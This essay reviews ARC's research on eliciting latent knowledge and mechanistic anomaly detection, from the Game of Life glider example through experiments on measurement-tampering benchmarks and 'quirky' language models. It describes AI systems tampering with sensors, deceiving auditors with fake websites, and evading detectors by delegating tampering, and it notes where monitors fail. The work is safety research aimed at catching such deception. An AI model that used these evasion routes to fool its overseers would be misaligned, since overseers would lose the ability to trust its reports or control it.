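The diamond example starts with a list of reasons that someone has already found. Christiano's Game of Life example shows where such a reason might come from. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at each step according to simple rules about neighbouring cells. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell to the right and one cell down after four steps.

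Suppose some scientists know none of this but have two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and report whether their own cell is alive. They notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like. The delay is consistent with their guess, because a glider moves one cell diagonally every 4 steps and so takes 100 steps to travel 25 cells.

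Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they fired independently, both would fire on 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of steps, or 0.0001 percent. The scientists see both fire on 0.01 percent of steps, 100 times as often. Christiano first gave the expected figure as 0.00001 percent, until a reader pointed out the extra zero.

The scientists train a model to reproduce the sensor readings. Suppose it does so by filling a large grid at random, with 10 percent of cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps. The scientists look for an argument about how this model works to explain the pairs.

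The crudest argument is to assume that all cells are independent, which gives about 5 percent alive after one step and about 0.75 percent after two. The later numbers are wrong because neighbouring cells soon become strongly correlated. More importantly, the argument includes no connection between A and B, so it predicts only the cases where they occur together by chance.

A better argument adds that a glider on the right diagonal, if nothing gets in its way, sets off A and then, 100 steps later, B. The five cells that make up a given glider shape are all alive at the start with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. A glider passes through four different shapes, which gives 0.004 percent, the figure Christiano uses. The predicted rate is now 40 times the rate of coincidences but still less than half of what the scientists observe, partly because the argument ignores gliders that form later.

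The scientists check a new pair of firings by looking at what happened inside the model. If the five cells appeared and the path was clear, the explanation covers this pair. If not, something else produced the pair.

It is better to judge an explanation by how much of the correlation between the sensors it covers than by how many pairs it covers. Christiano imagines a fuller argument in which gliders produce pairs at a rate of 0.004 percent, coincidences at 0.0001 percent, and another pattern called an acorn at 0.000001 percent. Gliders then account for about 97.5 percent of the pairs and coincidences for about 2.4 percent. If the scientists require an explanation to cover 99.9 percent of the pairs, they can't leave coincidences out. But coincidences add nothing to the correlation, because independent sensors would produce them too. Gliders account for 99.975 percent of the excess over chance,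 and acorns account for the rest. An explanation that leaves out acorns therefore still meets the 99.9 percent requirement, and the scientists can flag acorns as possibly not gliders.

The same test should catch deliberate deception, such as a machine built inside the game to convince the scientists that a glider has passed, because such machines would explain only a tiny part of the correlation in the training data. The test should also reject cases where one glider hits A and another happens to hit B.

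The test has a weakness with glider guns, which are patterns that keep producing gliders. These gliders are real, but the test would flag them because they didn't arise by chance when the grid filled up, which is how the explanation accounts for gliders. Christiano points out that the scientists wanted a glider detector, not an anomaly detector.

He suggests looking for the latest event that the two sensors have in common. The scientists would consider only explanations that cover the correlation in the training data and also account for each sensor firing in the new case. Any such explanation would have to include that a glider passing A goes on to B, and that one passed A this time. Together, these facts explain why both sensors fired, wherever the glider came from. If two unrelated events set off the sensors, an explanation could account for each firing without connecting them, and the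 test would flag the pair.

Christiano is not sure that this works, because a correlation is a fact about many cases and it isn't obvious what it means for A and B to be correlated in a single case. ARC thought it could make sense of the idea for one kind of explanation, called cumulant propagation, but did not know how far that would extend.

### What counts as an explanation

The argument in the glider example is short enough that the scientists could read it and see that a glider is five cells in a certain pattern. Christiano doesn't want to depend on people understanding the argument, because he doubts that they could do so for a model with trillions of parameters. He told a reader that the scientists never need to follow the argument themselves. Their method still has to examine the model's internals, even if nobody reads what it finds.

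A computer can only do this if someone defines "explanation" precisely. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which Xu discussed in his interview with Filan as a way to formalise what a mechanism is. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is final, a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that further arguments may change. Quantities are presumed independent until someone points out a connection between them, as in the step from independent cells to gliders.

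In 2022 the Alignment Research Center divided its effort among three problems: defining such arguments, using them to tell whether a behaviour has its normal cause, and finding them. It also thought causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, might supply a definition, and expected similar difficulties with either approach.

Christiano was optimistic even though finding explanations seemed hard. One plausible approach was to learn the features a model uses and then work backwards from its output. In the known cases where this failed, training also seemed unable to produce an honest reporter, even with correct labels. If so, any solution to ELK would face the same difficulties.

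### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC took up a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate how often a model does something by analysing the model's structure, and to do this better than the usual method of running the model on random inputs and counting.

The post illustrates the advantage with a model whose output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophic output by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million runs.

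ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, there is a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights and a short explanation of the network. The method should be "mechanistic" and at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to work on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

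"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, the method must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred tests on different *n*-bit inputs all return 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic method would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because the tests cover only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs. The method would change its estimate for the others only if it had an explanation that covered them. A model's good behavior in every test would therefore not count as evidence that it behaves well in untested situations.

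The clearest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These simple networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number.

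Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants give the averages, the next give the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the inputs' known cumulants, approximates the cumulants after the first layer, uses those for the next layer, and continues to the output without running any example through the network. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer.

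In theory, the best version reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, Wu and colleagues beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer, which matters most for catastrophes.

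This is progress on the kind of explanation that ARC hoped to use for anomaly detection, but it is still far from what the vault example would require. A network of that size has 327,680 weights, while the largest models have trillions. A random network also has no learned mechanism for keeping track of a diamond, so nothing in it corresponds to a normal reason. ARC has also worked on a two-layer network with a trained second layer, and in 2025 it reported substantial progress but no finished method. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers other, purely mathematical problems, such as counting the solutions to random logical formulas.

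Training makes explanations harder to find because it builds structure into the weights that may be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing except what it does. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in June 2026 that it therefore wants to watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. The explanation could be as large as the model and just as unreadable to people. If building it took as much computing as the training itself, the total computing would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

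Building such an explanation automatically would require a score that a search procedure could use to pick the better of two explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses whether such a score can exist, and gives a reason for hope. Ordinary training produces models that predict well, even though one could raise similar doubts about it. A model with too little room to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall has to replace such facts with a general theory at some point, and it isn't obvious how training would make that happen at the right time.

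ARC has few results on this part of the plan. The June account, whose author speaks only for himself, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a model's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also can't begin to say how anomaly detection would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

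Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding these explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help define goals by the causes of what people observe, as in the diamond example. ARC has spent little time on that idea recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

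These odds are low, but Christiano doesn't see a safer alternative. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. ARC's approach is at least specific enough that its failure would be noticeable, and he thinks there is a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

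## Honest protection by a method never seen in training

A thief may one day try to rob a vault whose trusted data covers only nights without thieves. If the AI then protects the diamond in a new way, the camera image showing the diamond in place has a new cause, just as it does when someone fakes the image. Premise 4 holds only if a detector can distinguish the rescue from the fake with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

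### Three paths to a safe-looking diamond

In an appendix to its November 2022 post, the Alignment Research Center drew this problem as a graph of causes. The vault in the graph has two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Three paths lead to a good reading on both:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, and both sensors show it.
2. Someone tries, but a clever defence stops the theft, so the diamond is safe, and both sensors show it.
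3. A robber takes the diamond and falsifies both sensors.

Christiano believed that the detector could probably distinguish falsified sensors from a stopped theft, as the overseers want. But he wrote that anomaly detection may "work too well", because the detector may also distinguish a stopped theft from a night when nobody attempts one. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, the detector may flag a clever defence even though the predictor models exactly how that defence works.

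Xu told Filan that an AI that has never built a wall or manipulated a sensor would set off a simple detector by doing either, so it could do little to stop a robber.

Making the detector more tolerant doesn't solve this. Under Christiano's scoring procedure, if a defence is rarer than tampering, any ε small enough to let the defence pass also lets tampering pass, as with the old fire door.

Overseers could instead review each flag and make exceptions. In Xu's version, people inspect each new mechanism and add it to an approved list if it is harmless. He thinks this suits a world that changes slowly, where people have time to inspect and the AI doesn't need to take actions they don't understand, but a robbery in progress leaves little time. The inspectors would also have to check whether the diamond is really there without relying on the reporter, because a human simulator's false "yes" would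 lead them to approve a theft too.

Refusing everything new can be just as bad. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and an AI might have to deflect it by some unprecedented means. An AI that used the distraction to attack people would also be doing something unprecedented. Simple honest answers and anomaly flags are therefore enough only if a detector can separate these cases, since overseers who can't tell them apart risk a catastrophe whether they approve the plan or not.

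Christiano saw some value in a detector that can't recognize honest protection by a new method. An AI restricted to familiar causes could still perform at a superhuman level, and might carry out plans that nobody understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the same mechanism as before. If the aim is only to catch a model that turns against its operators, it may also be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human supervision. But for ELK, he considered it absolutely necessary that the detector work in new situations.

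### How common the false alarms would be

David Matolcsi (2025), who used to work at ARC and became doubtful about this part of its plan, gives an extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Nobody uses nanobots, which are microscopic robots, in the trusted data. A robber sends a swarm of them to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault.

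It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed "for the usual reason". Its atoms kept their arrangement in the normal way, but it is back in place because of a battle that resembles nothing in the trusted data. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could define "the usual reason" so that it excludes tampering but includes this rescue.

According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed with him that a detector based only on trusted examples would raise false alarms in cases like this, but disagreed about how strange a case would have to be. He expected constant false alarms, whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drilling machine. Others expected an AI that wasn't tampering to set off the detector only in more outlandish situations. He wasn't sure the disagreement was even meaningful, since nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like.

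ARC often set the difficulty aside by assuming a slow model that overseers already trust. A faster model learns the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where it does something the slow model would not have done. A nanobot defence would then be normal if the slow model would have chosen it too. This defines an anomaly, but the detector still has to find anomalies without running the slow model each time. Matolcsi doubts this is feasible. A strong chess program and a search through every possible game often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's internal activity to parts of the search.

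Vaniver, a commenter on the 2022 post, argued that new methods are the typical important case. For example, people want a powerful AI to find a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can cure today. The trusted data contains no such cure, so the cure can't work "for the normal reason".

Christiano replied in the same Alignment Research Center discussion that overseers want the patient to *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but don't need the patient to *remain healthy* for the normal reason. Vaniver had partly anticipated this, granting that "Is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason behind it, but doubted that the approach would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Nobody has a trusted example of a working one. Overseers could still ask whether the people who depend on the sphere are alive and well, but not whether its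 design is good.

The reply makes the task clearer but doesn't show that a detector can do it. Christiano said he was more confident in ARC's choice of research problem than in its strategy for new situations. He doubted that anyone could say much about such situations before solving the simpler case, in which the world stays as it was in training.

### Using two sensors to find the diamond

The detector has to ignore how the AI protected the diamond while still checking how the diamond came to appear on camera. It could try to do this by examining only part of the system. Xu imagines one network that proposes an action, a second that predicts what the cameras will show, and a third that looks for a diamond in the prediction. If the detector doesn't examine the first network, the AI can think up plans in new ways without triggering an alarm.

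But the effects of the plan may be new. Filan imagined an AI that had protected the diamond in training by building walls. The devil then appears and offers to leave the diamond alone if the AI beats him at chess. Even without the network that chose to play, the predictor has to account for the game to forecast that the diamond will be safe. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism from the one in training.

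Christiano doesn't think the problem can be fixed with a single sensor. The causes of the sensor's reading form one path, and the reading alone can't show which point on that path is "the diamond is safe". A second sensor provides another path. Overseers can trace both readings back through their causes and stop at the first point where the paths meet, as in the test for gliders that come from a gun. For the camera and the pressure plate, that point should be the diamond itself.

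As with the gliders, the common cause makes the sensors agree more often than they would by chance. In Xu's example, a diamond is present half the time in training, and both sensors report it 50 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

Christiano's repair uses this agreement between the sensors in four steps:

1. Explain why the camera and the plate so often look good together in the trusted data. The explanation consists of separate links, such as "a safe diamond makes the camera look good" and "a safe diamond makes the two sensors agree".
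2. Consider every part of that explanation that still covers at least 1 − ε of the agreement in the trusted data.
3. For a new plan, keep only the parts that also explain why the camera looks good and, separately, why the plate looks good.
4. Find the remaining part that explains the *least* of their agreement under the new plan. If it explains little, flag the plan.

The third step, which his earlier procedure lacked, keeps the detector from flagging new defences. Without it, the detector could leave out "a wall stops the robber", which hardly matters in the trusted data, and then flag the wall because nothing explained the good readings. The new step makes the detector keep that link, because neither reading makes sense without it.

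| What happens | What explains each reading | Can the detector leave out the link to their agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of wall stops the robber | The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond produces both readings | No, because a safe diamond produced almost all the agreement in the trusted data | The plan passes |
| The robber falsifies both sensors | Tampering produces each reading | Yes, because tampering produced almost none of it | The detector flags the plan |

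A heuristic argument can explain why each sensor looks good without explaining why both do. This seems absurd, as Xu acknowledged when he described the idea to Filan, and it makes sense only because a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't have to include every consequence of what it assumes. Suppose both sensors malfunction at once in one case out of a thousand. Assuming that this never happens would lose only a thousandth of the explanation on average, but all of it in a case where someone has manipulated both sensors, and that difference is the warning sign.

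Xu also shows how the repair would change the search for plans. A robber arrives, and the AI can pull any of five levers at a cost of $1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall, and the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest good-looking result would select the two sensor levers for $2 and let the robber in. If the search also requires a reason for the sensors to agree, the $3 wall becomes the cheapest plan that passes.

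Filan objected that tampering can have a common cause too. If a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, they probably will, so its intention seems to explain why they agree. Xu replied that wanting a result doesn't explain why a particular action achieves it. A detailed explanation would have to include how the action manipulates each sensor, and the detector could then leave out the connection between the two. Xu wasn't sure how accurate this reply was.

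The objection is more serious if, in the trusted data, the AI was already trying to make the diamond look safe, because that intention would then be part of the normal reason it looks safe. Xu didn't have a full answer, but he suggested comparing the AI with an untrained one, whose actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor. He also thought the problem was simpler for a model that only makes predictions.

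The repair can also miss a theft if the overseers choose the wrong sensors. If a thief leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight, the camera and the plate still agree for much the same reason as before, because both are responding to a real object on the pedestal. The detector could catch the swap by comparing today's picture with yesterday's, since a copied diamond makes them match for a different reason. The Alignment Research Center expects the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do, but someone still has to find enough of them to rule out each kind of fake.

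Improving the sensors causes another difficulty. Filan pointed out that an AI that keeps people healthy may also make them better at noticing problems on camera, which would change how often two observers agree. Xu's fallback is to let people make all such improvements themselves, a few at a time. If they add a sixth camera, the AI ignores it until they have used the first five to collect new trusted data. If they upgraded all the cameras at once, they might have no way to check that the people on camera were still alive.

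ARC mostly set the repair aside in 2022 because whether it works depends on how researchers eventually define explanations. Xu thought that most likely none of the programme would work. But if anomaly detection worked in familiar situations, he expected it to work in new ones too, because there seemed to be many ways to attempt it.

### When two causes can't be told apart

Even with the right sensors, the repair works only if a computer can tell a real diamond from tampering in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to explore how this could fail. To test a number *n*, someone picks a random smaller number *a* and computes *a*ⁿ. If dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*, *n* passes.

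Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a few tries. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which pass for every *a*. One of them is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, or 561 − 1. This coincidence is why 561 passes, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors.

If the Fermat test were the only one available, someone who asked an AI for a prime with some rare property might get a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, a predictor could forecast smiling faces both when people are happy and when someone has falsified the cameras, without ever computing which is true. Even an honest reporter could not then get the answer from the predictor.

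Better tests do distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knew of no clearly different mechanisms that every efficient test fails to tell apart. But it gave only about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no such version exists, overseers will need to use some property of tampering other than its being unusual.

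### Removing part of the plan

One such property is that partial tampering looks suspicious. Matolcsi describes a proposal based on this, which he sees as a successor to the two-sensor repair. Suppose the AI plans to let a robber take the diamond while it feeds a false picture to each of two cameras. If someone removes one false picture from the plan, one camera will show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

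By contrast, when an honest plan fails, the cameras still agree. Suppose the AI intends to lock the door and lower a steel grate. Without the lock, the robber may get in and take the diamond, but then both cameras will show an empty pedestal.

Overseers would therefore remove parts of each plan, have the predictor forecast what the cameras would show, and reject the plan if any version produced contradictory footage. They wouldn't have to compare the plan with the trusted data, so a completely new defence could pass. If they removed half of the AI's nanobots, for example, the robber might win, but the footage would still be consistent.

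Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has four objections. The most basic is that nobody knows how to do it well. If the plan were in English, overseers could delete half the sentences, but an AI may write its plans in a notation that people can't read. He still supports trying crude deletions, which might reveal something, and adding noise to the AI's internal activity to see whether signs of deception appear. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that explanations would provide a more principled way to remove some of the reasons a plan works. To his knowledge, nobody had developed this, though he says he may have misunderstood the proposal. ARC's June 2026 account doesn't include a method either.

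He also points out that the number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 50-step plan has about 10¹⁵ subsets. This worries him less, because he expects an efficient search would probably be enough. In the two-camera example, keeping or removing each false picture at random would produce a contradiction about half the time. A plan designed to resist the test would be harder to expose. In ARC's example, an AI shuts down if its actions stop matching a code, so overseers would have to remove both the shut-off device and one of the false pictures to see a contradiction.

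The AI could also avoid the test by hiring people to tamper with the cameras, or by building another AI to do it. The plan might then contain only one relevant step. If overseers removed that step, nobody would tamper with the cameras, and if they kept it, both cameras would show the same false picture. Removing part of the plan would therefore be unlikely to make the cameras contradict each other.

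ARC suggests removing parts of the explanation instead. The explanation would include separate facts about how the hired people falsify each camera, and leaving one out should make the cameras' footage inconsistent. Matolcsi doesn't see how this would work in general. The explanation of an honest defence depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the forecast would still make sense without them.

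The post on distinguishing mechanisms offers other answers to the problem of delegation. Overseers could watch closely for signs that an AI is handing work to someone else, and could have friendly AI systems delegate the defence of the sensors in the same way. ARC also notes that whoever receives the job still has to tamper deliberately, so a method that recognises deliberate tampering might extend to outside agents, if it works at all. That seems more plausible for a second AI, which overseers might be able to inspect, than for hired people, whom they would have to catch using the predictor's inferences about their plans. ARC accepts that it must eventually deal with such cases but doesn't want to abandon a method over them before getting it to work for a single AI.

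The remaining objection concerns a robber who tries to falsify the cameras himself. An honest AI would protect the diamond and guard both cameras. If overseers remove the steps that protect the diamond and the steps that guard one camera, that camera will show the robber's false picture and the other will show an empty pedestal. The test would therefore reject an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. A skilled robber has good reason to hide the theft, so the false alarm would occur in the kind of robbery the owner needed an AI to prevent.

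## Experiments with language models that report false results

Nobody has built the vault's AI, but researchers can test parts of the argument on ordinary language models. To test Premise 3, they take a model that produces some good-looking results for the wrong reason and check whether its internal activity differs in those cases. They can then test Premise 4 by checking whether a detector finds those cases without flagging harmless new ones.

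Most of these experiments score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

### Diamonds, audits and unit tests

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, which can add or remove objects or rewrite the vault's functions. Three print statements then measure how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond".

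In one example, the protector rewrites the functions that report shine and description so that they always return a diamond's values. The robber takes the diamond, and a rock of the same hardness remains in the vault. The shine, description and hardness measurements all look right even though the diamond is gone.

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built three more datasets on the same pattern. Each has several measurements, a true outcome that the measurements are supposed to track, and a trusted set in which they always track it.

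| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | Trusted examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness and description of the vault's contents | The vault contains a diamond | Programs built only from actions that never fake a good measurement | CodeGen, 350 million parameters |
| Stories | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The company's account really holds the target sum | Stories in simple language, from a smaller set of prompts | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
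| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | A particular editing rule applied | Lists of rules without edits that imitate those features | MPT, 7 billion |
| Functions | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The function is correct | Functions of four lines or fewer | CodeGen, 2 billion |

GPT-4 wrote the stories. In each one, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and explains its plan, which may be to build a fake bank website for the auditor. GPT-4 also supplied the true outcome and the measurements, which are its predictions of what the auditor would find. In some stories, the AI earns its profit by hacking or forgery without deceiving the auditor. These stories are meant to stop detectors from relying on suspicious words.

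The text dataset is more contrived. A prompt lists rules such as "if the text is technical, add an action film", and the last rule adds all three measured features. If the last rule does not apply but earlier rules happen to add similar features, every measurement is positive for the wrong reason.

In all four datasets, the detectors had to separate real successes from fake ones, where every measurement looked good but the outcome had not happened. They could use the measurements on every example but had true labels only for the trusted set.

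### What the 2023 detectors could find

Roger and colleagues first trained each model to predict the measurements, which made it a small version of the vault's predictor. Most of their detectors then added a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They tried five methods beyond the simplest baselines:

- Train a probe on the trusted examples and hope that it learns the true outcome, which there coincides with the measurements.
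- Train a probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradict one another, and treat similar activity elsewhere as evidence of tampering.
- Train a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- Erase the part of the activations that encodes "all measurements are good" before training a probe on the trusted set.
- Retrain the model on individual measurements, but never on the combined verdict for untrusted examples where all of them look good. The hope is that the verdict stays connected to the true outcome and not to signs of tampering.

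Roger and colleagues used two baselines, a model trained only on the trusted set and the measurement predictor's confidence. For an upper bound, they trained a probe with the true labels, which real overseers would not have.

The contradiction probe did best overall. On the diamond programs it reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.91 for the strangeness probe and 0.89 for the retrained model. It was also the best detector on the stories, where some simpler methods scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake successes as more genuine than real ones. On text properties it beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling. On functions no method beat the baselines, and all fell well short of the ceiling.

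The size of the gap on the first two datasets, diamonds and stories, is less clear because Roger and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in their results section that no technique comes close to the probe with true labels on either dataset, but in their discussion they write that the best techniques almost match it on both. The first description fits the stories dataset better, since they also call the probe with true labels nearly perfect there and their best detector far from perfect.

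The success on diamonds supports Premise 3 in a simple setting. The contradiction probe learns from tampering that fooled only some of the measurements and also works on tampering that fooled all of them, so the two must have left something similar in the model. Like the later proposal to remove parts of a plan, the probe relies on the idea that incomplete tampering leaves measurements that contradict each other. Roger and colleagues also kept a quarter of the complicated actions out of each dataset and tested the detectors on programs that used them. The scores barely changed, which is encouraging for catching tricks that nobody has seen before.

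The function dataset lacks that structure. An honest programmer's wrong function usually passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are not a sign of cheating. The model may also never work out whether the whole function is correct, since it could predict each test by checking only the lines that the test runs. It also predicted the tests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for individual measurements of the diamond, and a probe cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks.

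The diamond result is weaker than it looks. When Roger and colleagues replaced the programming language's keywords with random letters, neither the predictions nor the detectors got much worse. The model apparently relied more on patterns in the data than on any understanding of code. The programs were also machine-generated, so those patterns may not exist elsewhere.

They also left a difficult kind of program out of the evaluation. In these programs the diamond is safe and all the measurements are good, but at least one measurement would have been good even without the diamond, as when a protector guards the diamond and also leaves a decoy. Half of the programs they generated were of this kind. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to train an AI not to tamper, because it doesn't matter much whether the AI gets credit for a decoy that changed nothing. But the omission is a serious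 problem for testing Premise 4, because one would expect false alarms when an honest defence has something suspicious in it.

### Alice and Bob

Later in 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested both halves of the proposal on the same models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They built 12 datasets of questions and trained 96 "quirky" models, which answer truthfully when the name Alice appears with the question and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer by accident.

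Mallen and colleagues trained probes to read the true answer from the model's activations while the model was giving Bob's answer. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it.

The 89 percent is the share of the AUROC lost under Bob's rule that the probe recovered, not the share of answers it got right. Suppose a model's own output separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in Alice's contexts and 0.55 in Bob's. A probe that recovered 89 percent of that gap would score 0.55 + 0.89 × 0.40, or about 0.91, in Bob's contexts.

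The result on harder questions is more useful, since overseers can only label questions they can answer. But a probe's task is easier in these models than it would be in the vault. Training rewarded the models for giving the true answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which encouraged them to keep computing it. True labels also penalize a probe for following Bob's rule, which makes mistakes on questions that people can check. They wouldn't penalize it for following the human simulator in the vault, which makes no mistakes on the training data.

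To test the second half of the proposal, Mallen and colleagues used a mechanistic anomaly detector, which flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Taken alone, this result strongly supports both premises, because the faulty rule left a trace and a detector fitted only to normal behaviour found it.

### More names, worse detection

Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detector's task was easier than it seemed. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every faulty one "Bob", and the trusted data contained only Alice, so a detector could do well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Two of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, the research group that had developed the quirky models.

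So in 2025 they made the names harder to use. They chose 16 names to play Alice's part and 16 to play Bob's, trained each detector on four of the Alice-like names, and tested it on the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. When they compared the old and new versions on one model, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock).

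They used two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a long list of detectors. A typical one measures the *Mahalanobis distance*. It records the average activations μ on trusted data and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary, and then gives a new case with activations *h* the score

(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

A deviation counts for much more in a direction where the trusted data hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot. Other detectors measure how isolated a case is from its nearest neighbours. Still others estimate how much the answer would change if someone disturbed various parts of the model, which comes closer to measuring a mechanism because it shows what the answer depends on.

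No detector worked on every model and task. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that had only trusted data to learn from:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to treat the names differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
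| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

The best of these detectors averaged 0.85 over all tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Some of Llama's scores were low because, on three tasks, the model had not learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect. Without those tasks, the 0.76 average would rise to 0.84.

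For populations and sentiment, detection stayed close to chance even though Llama did learn the faulty rules. Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection depends on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations lie, which they measured by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can evidently follow a different rule while its activations change only slightly compared with their ordinary variation.

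A change in the harmless cases also caused problems for the detectors. The answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but kept the dataset to see how the detectors would perform. They did badly even on Mistral, and scored below 0.5 on Llama. This is a small example of Premise 4's problem, because honest answers to the hard questions also looked unlike anything in the trusted set. Such a shift doesn't always defeat the detectors, though. The populations dataset had a similarly extreme one, and detectors on Mistral still averaged 0.91 there.

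The results for Sentiment on Mistral distinguish the two premises most clearly. Detectors that used only the trusted data averaged 0.49, and the best reached 0.76. A detector that also used the unlabelled test cases, and could therefore search for directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones, scored 0.975. The faulty rule had left a clear trace, as Premise 3 requires, but the trusted data alone were not enough to identify which differences mattered.

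Assuming access to test cases is reasonable when overseers can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but much less so for the first attempt at a catastrophe. The faulty cases were also common in this test data, whereas a real attack might appear once among millions of harmless cases.

Bob's rule gives the correct answer to many questions. Johnston and colleagues scored those questions separately and found that detection worked about as well as on questions where the rule was wrong, which suggests that the detectors weren't simply reacting to wrong answers. One detector on Mistral scored 0.84 when the two rules agreed and 0.81 when they differed. A mechanistic detector should behave this way, since it should flag even a correct answer if it comes from the wrong process. However, a detector that responded to the names would do the same, and the extra names make that explanation less likely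 but don't rule it out.

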